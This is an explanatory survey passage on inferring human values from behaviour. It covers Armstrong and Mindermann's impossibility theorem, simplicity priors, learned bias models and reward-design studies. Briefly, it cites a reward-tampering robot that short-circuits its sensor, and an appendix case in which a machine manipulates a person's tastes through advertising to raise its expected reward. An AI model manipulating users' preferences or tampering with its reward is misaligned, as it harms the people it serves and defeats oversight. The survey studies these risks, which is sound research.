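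People do not usually act without regard to what they want, as this planner does, but ordinary human weaknesses can create the same ambiguity. Suppose Alice works at home in two rooms, a study and a kitchen, and on each turn she can stay where she is or change rooms. From the study she goes to the kitchen, and once there she stays. She may like the kitchen, or she may want to finish a paper in the study but be unable to resist the snacks. A helpful robot would leave her alone in the first case and remove the snacks in the second, but her moves are the same in both.

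Armstrong and Mindermann construct three further explanations that fit any policy, which they call degenerate. One combines the indifferent planner, which always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The last reverses both parts: an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever the person does has a reward of −1. For Alice, the three reward functions are:

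| State and action | Does Alice do this? | Reward for the indifferent planner | Reward for the greedy planner | Reward for the anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the study, go to the kitchen | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| In the study, stay | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the kitchen, stay | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| In the kitchen, go to the study | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs predict her moves perfectly, but they would lead a robot to treat her differently. With the zero reward, the robot has no reason to do anything. With the greedy planner's reward, it concludes that Alice never makes a mistake, so it cannot improve on what she does. With the anti-greedy planner's reward, it tries to get her out of the kitchen and keep her in the study. This might happen to help her finish the paper, but the same robot would keep a diligent writer away from her desk.

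### How much a robot can lose

A robot that does not know Alice's reward function could look for a policy that does reasonably well under every reward function she might have. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a theorem that limits how well this can work. They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a person's behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of the best policy.

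Let Reg(ρ, R) be the regret of a robot with policy ρ under the reward function R. For every ρ,

max Reg(ρ, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(ρ′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions. The one on the right is over all policies ρ′ as well, so it is the worst regret that any robot could have.

The proof uses the reward function R with the largest gap between its best possible total, M, and its worst possible total, m. This gap, M − m, is the worst possible regret. The negative of R, −R, has a best possible total of −m. If the robot earns V under R, it earns −V under −R, so its regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half the worst possible regret. Alice's behaviour excludes neither R nor −R, so the robot cannot rule out the one that gives the larger regret.

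Suppose a robot decides which room Alice is in for each of ten turns. Under one reward function, every turn in the kitchen is worth +1 and every turn in the study is worth −1, and under the other the signs are reversed. The best total is 10 and the worst is −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A robot that always chooses the kitchen has a regret of either 0 or 20. A robot that splits the turns equally between the rooms has a regret of 10 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

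The bound concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a robot is likely to lose this much. Everitt and colleagues themselves call their theorem unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. They conclude that researchers should state precisely what the connection is. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy under a given reward function is

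P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without the prior P(p), this likelihood is undefined, and the observer cannot apply Bayes' rule. An experiment that assumes Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β gives one planner a probability of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows only from statements about what is.

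### Why more environments need not help

Observing the same person under different dynamics often resolves the ordinary ambiguity of IRL. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer can choose the dynamics freely, a small number of environments is enough to recover the reward up to harmless choices such as its units. But the proof requires the person to act optimally in every environment.

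Without that requirement, extra environments may not help at all. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R)

A person who pursues R with planner p therefore behaves exactly like one who pursues −R with planner −p. This is true in every environment, so watching Alice in new ones, such as with her kitchen locked, the snacks hidden or her desk moved, would not tell us which pair describes her.

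Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, who has smoked for many years and would continue even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his choices well in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but most people would hesitate to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans argue that even unlimited data from random hypothetical situations would not lead a standard inverse reinforcement learning program to his true values.

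Even the Boltzmann formula can be interpreted in two ways that behaviour cannot distinguish. Suppose that on the six-cell map, Alice dislikes grass but steps onto it 27% of the time. IRL researchers usually treat such steps as mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who use the same kind of formula assume the person always chooses the best action but knows something the observer does not. Alice might be running late, for example. A robot should steer her around the grass if she is making a mistake, but not if she is in a hurry.

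The problem becomes more serious when the machine can influence the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can change what someone does, for instance through manipulative advertising. If Alice then buys the product, she may be rational and want it, or her wants may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden her planner. Even if the machine assigns a low but nonzero probability to the first explanation, it may get a higher expected reward by giving her a taste that is very easy to satisfy, as long as this reduces reward only slightly under her original reward function.

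### Whether simplicity can choose between explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not eliminate the degenerate pairs, even though these pairs look contrived. Scientists usually use this preference, known as Occam's razor, to choose among theories that fit the same data.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A common way to turn this into a prior is to halve a candidate's probability for each extra bit of program length.

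Suppose we have the shortest program that produces a planner and reward pair fitting Alice's behaviour. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for her policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, one line gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and another defines a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits her behaviour.

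The bound on the difference in complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting any pair (p, R) into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its negative (−p, −R), adds at most c bits. They prove that, in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and that (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits, because converting one into the other only requires changing two signs.

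Taking running time into account does not solve the problem either. The indifferent planner is fast because it ignores the reward and runs Alice's policy only once. The greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers, but if planners can read the program that computes a reward, a small shortcut makes the other two pairs fast as well. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex is not enough, because a pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

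### What is proved and what is conjectured

These proofs do not show that a simplicity prior prefers a degenerate pair to the sensible one, which matches human judgements of what Alice wants and where she goes wrong. Suppose c is 100 bits and the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,100 bits. If the sensible pair takes 1,010,000 bits, the prior favours a degenerate pair by a factor of at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰. But if the sensible pair is the simplest, it could be 100 bits shorter than a degenerate one, and the prior would then favour it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

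Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex, but they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would probably mean solving the original problem.

One argument is that human biases are complicated, and a sensible pair has to contain the size of every bias. For example, in an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. By contrast, the person never makes a mistake in the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is equally bad in the anti-greedy pair. However, the policy already includes what people would pay after seeing each number, so the sensible pair adds only the judgement that paying more because of a number is an error, while paying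 more for better chocolate is not. It is unclear how many bits that judgement takes.

A better argument is that people disagree about such judgements. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. A decomposition therefore reflects the person who made it as well as the person observed. This supports the view that sensible pairs need information that behaviour does not provide, but it does not show how complex they are compared with the simplest pair.

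Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to extract values from behaviour. This is weak evidence that no simple method exists, because people might have missed one.

The conjecture could be false if human brains work by combining something like wants with something like planning, a possibility the proofs do not exclude. The shortest program for Alice's behaviour might then compute her wants, apply her flawed planning, and output the result. A degenerate pair would have to include this whole program and add a few lines, so it would be longer than the sensible pair.

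Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate the result in terms of entropy H, which measures an observer's uncertainty:

H(R, p) > H(π)

If an observer who knows the policy still considers more than one compatible pair possible, the pair has more entropy than the policy. This does not prove the conjecture, because entropy measures uncertainty about which pair is correct, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program for one particular pair.

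The result about negatives does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, the pair with exactly opposite values is at most c bits longer. A ten-bit difference would still favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But which pair is shorter may depend on whether the language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which is unrelated to Alice.

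### Objections to the theorem

The most technical objection is that the result depends on the choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" produces the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and also that there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Their result therefore does not hold for every language, but a language designed this way would not help anyone find Alice's values, because its designer would need to know them already.

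The argument may also prove too much. We could explain the history of the universe by laws of physics and initial conditions, or by a single degenerate law that lists everything that happens. The degenerate law is only slightly more complex than the simplest explanation, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. This is a good reason to doubt that an explanation is impossible to rule out just because it is almost as simple as the simplest one. The analogy is imperfect because physicists can often test a theory by running a new experiment, while (p, R) and (−p, −R) make the same predictions about every possible experiment. A robot could use either pair to predict what Alice will do, but it would need the right one to help her.

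*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, notes that people routinely work out what others are trying to do, even when those others fail. The theorem seems to rule this out. The paper presents a program with a similar ability, which infers goals from both good and bad sequences of actions. The program assumes that the person plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Because it starts with this description of the planner, it does not contradict the theorem.

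Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Since behaviour and simplicity cannot produce this agreement, people must share other assumptions about which values are plausible and what counts as a reasonable choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem too obvious to mention, and programmers may include them without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in their data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. They conclude that a machine cannot learn values from unlabelled behaviour alone, and that normative assumptions have to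 serve as some of the labels.

Even if we could look inside a person's head, we would still need assumptions to infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. Reading her decision procedure could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew what each part of the procedure represents, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

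The researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument earlier, without the formal proof. He considers an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still considers it wide open.

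A more accurate model of a person's behaviour only makes a machine better at imitating that person. To do better than the person, the machine has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy cannot reveal this, so the model of mistakes is, in Christiano's words, "the main affair". Steinhardt and Evans show that accuracy may be little help in choosing between explanations even when they make different predictions. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details might do worse.

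Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is approximately correct. The exception does not cover tasks like designing a city or running a company. Most gridworlds are much more like driving than like designing a city.

### What this implies for the gridworld experiments

In the main gridworld experiments, the researchers fixed the form of the planner in advance. With the planner fixed, the theorem no longer applies, and only the ordinary ambiguity of IRL remains. But no observation in the experiments supported the choice of planner, so each success depended on a normative assumption.

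In the vase example from the previous section, finding the vase intact raised the probability that Alice minds breaking it from 50% to 88%. If β had been −1 instead of 1, meaning the robot assumed that she is more likely to pick worse routes, the same vase would have lowered the probability to 12%. The assumption about Alice determined the direction of the change, whose size depended on the dynamics and the vase.

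Suppose the Lavaland robot assumed that designers tend to write proxies that work badly on the training map. Every weight in its posterior would change sign, so it would conclude that the designer dislikes the target and prefers grass to dirt. But if the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the range of possible lava weights would stay the same. A pessimistic robot would still avoid the lava, and would now avoid the target too. It could have a perfect lava score while being wrong about everything the designer wanted, so its lava score cannot be used to test the normative assumption.

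The results are still useful, because the program guesses correctly about vases from one look at a room and the usual weak assumption. The data still matter under that assumption, since a robot that found the vase broken would estimate only a 12% chance that Alice minds. The assumption is also plausible in these cases. People who walk around a vase usually prefer it intact, and engineers who spend weeks adjusting a reward function are usually trying to make the robot work.

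The experiments with simulated people could not show whether the assumption is true, because the researchers had written both the reward and the planner. Hadfield-Menell's studies came closer to testing it, because people wrote the proxies for an objective that the researchers knew. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions about planners and rewards, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest. They point to an early attempt to learn the planner, which began with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

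## Experiments on the assumed model of human choice

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made this early attempt to learn the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A program that treats errors as random noise cannot tell that the student underestimated the work. A program that assumes the student overvalues the present might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Nobody knows every human bias in advance, so Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn them from behaviour.

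### Learning the biases along with the rewards

Shah and colleagues simulated all their demonstrators, which moved on random 14-by-14 maps with walls and seven cells that carried a positive or negative reward. Any step could slip sideways. One demonstrator planned perfectly and five had a bias. The myopic one looked only a few steps ahead. The overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and the underconfident one overestimated it. The other two overvalued immediate rewards. The naive one did not foresee this and stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann rule, for twelve in total.

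The learned planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward for every cell, and returned a probability for every move. Its structure imitated a standard planning method, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from the values of its neighbours. Training could adjust the network's internal settings, the rewards, or both, in small steps until the predicted moves matched the demonstrated ones. Each cell had its own reward, so the researchers supplied no hand-built features.

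Both algorithms assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. This assumption alone does not avoid the impossibility theorem, because a demonstrator who minimized the opposite reward would make the same moves on every map. Each therefore needs a further assumption.

One algorithm assumes that the researchers know the demonstrator's rewards on some maps. It trains the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then keeps the network fixed and infers the rewards on 1,000 other maps. The other algorithm uses no known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent on 7,000 separate maps, then uses it to make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

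To score each method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Planner used in the inference | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87.3 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 73.9 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
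| Network trained on known rewards | 86.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Joint training from a near-optimal start | 88.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choice | 98.1 | 8.7 | 71.9 |

Joint training earned 86.4% of the possible reward on average with a near-optimal start and 2.6% without one. The 2.6% was the same for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards barely depended on what the demonstrators wanted. Yet the network without the near-optimal start predicted behaviour better. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, against 63.6% for the network with that start. It also predicted the other eleven demonstrators' moves more accurately.

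The theorem makes this result unsurprising, because training only improves the match between predicted and demonstrated moves, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same moves. The inferred rewards can be any numbers that the learned planner turns into the demonstrated moves. Errors in the planner and the reward can also cancel on new maps, so good predictions there do not show that the reward is right. Starting with a near-optimal planner helps because training tends to settle on a pair close to the starting one, where a high reward still marks a cell that the demonstrator wants to reach. The starting point therefore served as a normative assumption, which the demonstrations could not have supplied.

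By contrast, the exact planner recovered nearly all the reward from the optimal demonstrator but predicted only 25.7% of the demonstrator's moves, not much better than choosing at random among the five available. Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to whether a method had found the right reward.

Joint training seems to have learned mainly whether a demonstrator was noisy, and it is less clear how much it learned about biases. Before joint training, the algorithm in effect assumes an optimal demonstrator. For the six noise-free demonstrators, joint training raised the average score only from 86.6% to 87.0%. For the six noisy ones, it raised the average from 47.4% to 85.8%, but a network that assumed Boltzmann choice scored 84.8%.

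The algorithm with known rewards did learn about systematic biases. It earned 98.5% and 98.8% on the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated demonstrators, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. However, it needs known rewards, which the theorem shows behaviour cannot provide.

In these tests, a wrong assumption about noise usually lowered the score more than a wrong assumption about bias. The exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on the five noise-free biased demonstrators, although it treated them as optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well here because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best cell reveals where it is. On the Boltzmann demonstrator, the exact planner scored only 8.7%. A planner that doesn't allow for random mistakes has to attribute every random step to a reward. Noise didn't always lower the score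 this much, and the exact planner still scored 92.1% on the noisy underconfident demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network. For the optimal demonstrator, using the network lowered the score by about ten points. Across all twelve demonstrators, however, the exact planner scored lower on average than either learning algorithm, so its advantage depends on the designer making the right assumption about noise.

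### When mistakes reveal preferences

A bias that the robot understands can even be an advantage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared simulated people with different biases, and gave the robot the correct model of each. They started from the standard formula for the value of a state under perfect planning:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each bias changes one part of this formula. A lower γ makes the person short-sighted, a distorted P makes them too optimistic or too sure of their control over events, and a softened maximum makes their choices noisy. Chan and colleagues tested eight biases on 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly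 rational person. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result does not mean that irrationality generally helps.

On the six-cell map, a perfectly rational person takes the detour whether the grass weight is −4 or −10, so the robot cannot infer the weight from the detour. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 steps onto the grass 27% of the time if the weight is −4, but only 0.09% of the time if it is −10. If the robot knows β, it can infer how much the person dislikes grass from how often they make this mistake.

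Systematic biases can help in a similar way. In a five-by-five gridworld, Chan and colleagues placed a large reward beyond a hole in the ice and sometimes a small one nearby. The rational person always went around the hole to the large reward, while a person who planned only five steps ahead went to the small reward if it was worth anything. The second person's path therefore revealed whether the small reward had any value.

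In a simulated driving task with four possible reward settings, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them. The probability that the robot assigned to the true setting typically stayed at about 25%, the same as a guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that probability rose to about 50%, because a driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake.

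The advantage disappears when the robot has the wrong model. If the robot assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 and the person had a systematic bias, the inference could be worse than the prior alone. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because the large one is too far away for them to plan for, and the robot concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

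A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Two models of short-sightedness could also be substituted for each other.

These results depend on simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that real people would be hard to use because researchers must know what each person really wants to score the inference, and they would have to infer that from behaviour or from what the person reports. If they misunderstood the person's biases, they would score the inference against the wrong objective. But Skalse and Abate cite a study that found observable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard choice models.

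### How much error the inference can tolerate

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) began by proving that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a very wrong reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

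In the proof, this person is irrationally drawn to tiny ranges of actions around the ones in the data. Suppose someone can choose any number from 0 to 1 and wants a low one, but is irrationally drawn to numbers extremely close to 1. If the robot sees a single choice of 1, it infers that the person wants a high number. The range can be so narrow that the model is almost perfect outside it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to match the data exactly.

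They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour peaks at one reward. Halving the model error halves the limit on the squared reward error.

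The bound requires a single reward that fits the data best, and strong log-concavity. Strong log-concavity rules out behaviour in which an action becomes less attractive as a weight increases and then more attractive again. Ordinary navigation can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a case on a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the unknown weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

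Their experiments supported the bound. On three simulated maps of eight by four cells, a person could walk past lava to a goal or stop at a less valuable waypoint. As the person became more short-sighted, or underestimated the risk of slipping by more, the reward error grew more slowly than the model error. But the only unknown in the reward was the value of the goal, a single number between 1 and 4, so the designer had already removed most of the ways the inference could fail.

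Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten real people playing a game in which they steered a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's location using models that ranged from near-optimal play to this imitation. The error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

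The biases came from real people, which makes this better evidence than a simulation. However, every improvement to the model mixed in more of the program that produced the demonstrations. A psychologist's improvements would not approach the right answer so directly. The game also set the players' goal, so the test measured their skill rather than their values.

Theoretical work is less reassuring. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer has unlimited data and ask which errors in the choice model still leave the inferred reward with the right best policies. If the model assumes perfect choice, any error can make those policies wrong. With the Boltzmann model, they are still right for anyone who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. This includes someone who is careful on ice and careless on gravel,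 although no single β describes them, but not a short-sighted person who usually heads for the wrong reward.

If the inferred reward must also rank all other policies correctly, inference with the Boltzmann model still works when β is wrong, but not when the model is wrong in any other way. A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, though Villin and colleagues point out that the range of allowed weights must be wide enough to include the rescaled ones. This is consistent with the finding that a high assumed β can badly mislead an observer, because that observer had only a few observations and a short list of candidate rewards, which may not include the rescaled one.

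A single β also cannot distinguish answers affected by a bias from those that were not. In work on human feedback for language models, Horter and colleagues adjust β for each response. They argue against lowering it for a whole question that tends to trigger a bias, because this also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias.

Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, none of the standard choice models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

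Suppose a person can reach a goal directly or through one intermediate cell. Add a bonus of 990 for the step into that cell and a penalty of 1,000 for the step out of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty counts as 990, so the two cancel and the person behaves the same whether or not their reward includes them. With a factor of 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, and the longer route gains 10 points. Scaling up the bonus and penalty makes the error arbitrarily large.

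Hand-built features can exclude this worst case, just as they ruled out the bonus for stepping down on the six-cell map. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but they note that the restricted set must still include the true reward.

They also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure reward error. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for reaching the goal differ by only 0.02, yet the first sends a robot to the goal and the second keeps it away. Rewards of 10 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same routes. Skalse and Abate add that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward. The results of Hong and colleagues are therefore most convincing for tasks with one or two unknown numbers on a known scale, which are closer to their own experiments than to a robot's work in a household.

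### People who are still learning

Most of this work assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the robot watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a service that recommends films to someone still finding out which films they like. The paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments on real or simulated people.

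The first case is a learner whose average loss per choice eventually falls to zero. A program that always predicts the learner's latest choice does almost as well as the learner, with a total loss at most 1 higher if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But the learner's choices may never reveal how it values the other options. For example, if someone watches only thrillers, their choices are consistent both with disliking comedies and with liking them just as much.

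The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. This person still sometimes chooses lesser options, so the program can infer how much they value each option from how often they choose it. If the person watches 73 thrillers and 27 comedies, and β is 1, the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. Early experiments distort the counts, but they matter less as the person watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the remaining error, assuming that the program knows β. As in the study by Chan and colleagues, continuing mistakes help the program infer preferences that it could not infer from perfect choices.

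Robots may also have to learn from several people, none of whom is very good at the task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this without the Boltzmann rule. The designer states a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour might fall short of the best possible, and the program keeps every reward consistent with all these limits. Kim and colleagues prove that the program can identify rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, as long as the demonstrations are varied enough. Their tests in a gridworld and on language models agreed with the theory.

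As an example of the method, take the six-cell map with a known gravel weight of −1 and goal weight of 10. One person takes the detour, and the designer declares this person optimal, so the grass weight is at most −3. Another person walks across the grass, and the designer declares that this person loses at most one point, so the grass weight is at least −4. The imperfect walker's choice therefore narrows the range to between −4 and −3.

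But this conclusion depends on the declared limits being correct. If the true weight is −4 and the designer declares that the second person loses at most half a point, the range becomes −3.5 to −3, which excludes the true reward. The two walks contain no evidence of this error.

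## Getting the missing inputs from people and language models

The designer of a gridworld experiment usually writes the features, the candidate objectives and the prior, and then scores the result. Several methods instead get one of these inputs from the person the robot works for or from a language model, a program trained on a large amount of human writing. The designer still supplies the rest, which limits what the robot can learn from the new source.

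### Asking the designer to compare rewards

In inverse reward design (IRD), the robot learns from one finished reward function. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the robot query the designer instead. Each query is a short list of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She wants a cheap flight, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The training environment offers flights for $6, $7 and $8. The following details fit these prices:

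| Flight | Layover | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = $14 |
| $7 | No | Yes | 7 + 3 = $10 |
| $8 | Yes | No | 8 + 5 = $13 |

Alice first writes a reward of −1 per dollar, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She then adds −5 for a layover, and the assistant picks the $7 flight. She stops there, having forgotten about overnight flights. If the assistant later chooses between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, it will buy the overnight flight, which is worse for her by a dollar.

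IRD alone would not prevent this. Even if the assistant knows that Alice's penalty for a layover is $5, it can infer from her finished reward only that her penalty for an overnight flight is less than $6, because the $7 flight is her best option for any penalty below that.

A query can narrow this down by making Alice compare two flights she does not want. Suppose it offers one reward that counts only the price and another that also subtracts 3 for an overnight flight. Neither penalizes layovers, so the first leads to the $6 flight and the second to the $8 flight. Alice picks the second reward because the $8 flight costs her $13 in total and the $6 flight $14. If she makes no mistakes, the assistant can infer that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

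To choose a query, the program calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy in bits, and E averages over the candidate rewards. The second term matters because an answer can be unpredictable without being informative. If Alice is indifferent between the two flights under every candidate reward, she picks each with probability 1/2, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

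Suppose the assistant considers overnight penalties of $1 and $3 equally likely, and Alice answers by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. She picks the second reward with probability 73% if the penalty is $3 and 27% if it is $1. Her answer has an entropy of 1 bit before the penalty is known and 0.84 bits after, so the query gives 0.16 bits of information about the penalty. A query that compares the price-only reward with Alice's own finished reward gives none, because it contrasts the $6 and $7 flights. Both are overnight, so she prefers the $7 flight by $4 whatever the penalty.

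Queries also remove one source of error in reward inference, because the robot has the exact list of options the designer saw. They reduce computation too, because the normalizing constant needs only one term for each reward in the query.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-shopping task and on a 10-by-10 gridworld with 20 hot and cold objects. In one comparison, small, randomly chosen queries led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five questions, although full IRD did better on the first question. Queries chosen for their information gain led to even lower regret.

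In another test, the true reward depended on products of features, while the queries contained only linear rewards. The program could still infer the true reward if its candidate rewards included such products. If it wrongly assumed a linear reward, it became confident but had high regret on new maps, even with good queries.

The researchers supplied 20 features and a list of up to a million candidate rewards that included the true one. They also simulated the designer, using the same β of 0.5 that the program assumed. In the flight example, someone had already recorded which flights were overnight. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method, like IRD, cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from training, such as lava.

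### A separate reward for each map

Designers may also find it easier to write several rewards than one. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe the slider studies in which people wrote a separate reward for each map. The robot treats each reward as evidence about the same true weights and multiplies the likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

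The rewards for different maps do not have to agree. A designer might give gravel −1 and grass −4 on one map, then gravel −10 and rock −25 on another. The two gravel weights conflict if the robot takes them literally, but IRD uses only the routes each reward produces. The first map therefore gives evidence about gravel and grass, and the second about gravel and rock.

In the two main studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one shared reward and led to 69.8% less regret on new maps. When Ratner and colleagues varied the maps in follow-up experiments, writing separate rewards took 25.7% less time on average and led to 43.6% less regret. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to other problems, because the researchers had chosen the original gridworld maps so that no map contained every terrain, which turned out to favour the method.

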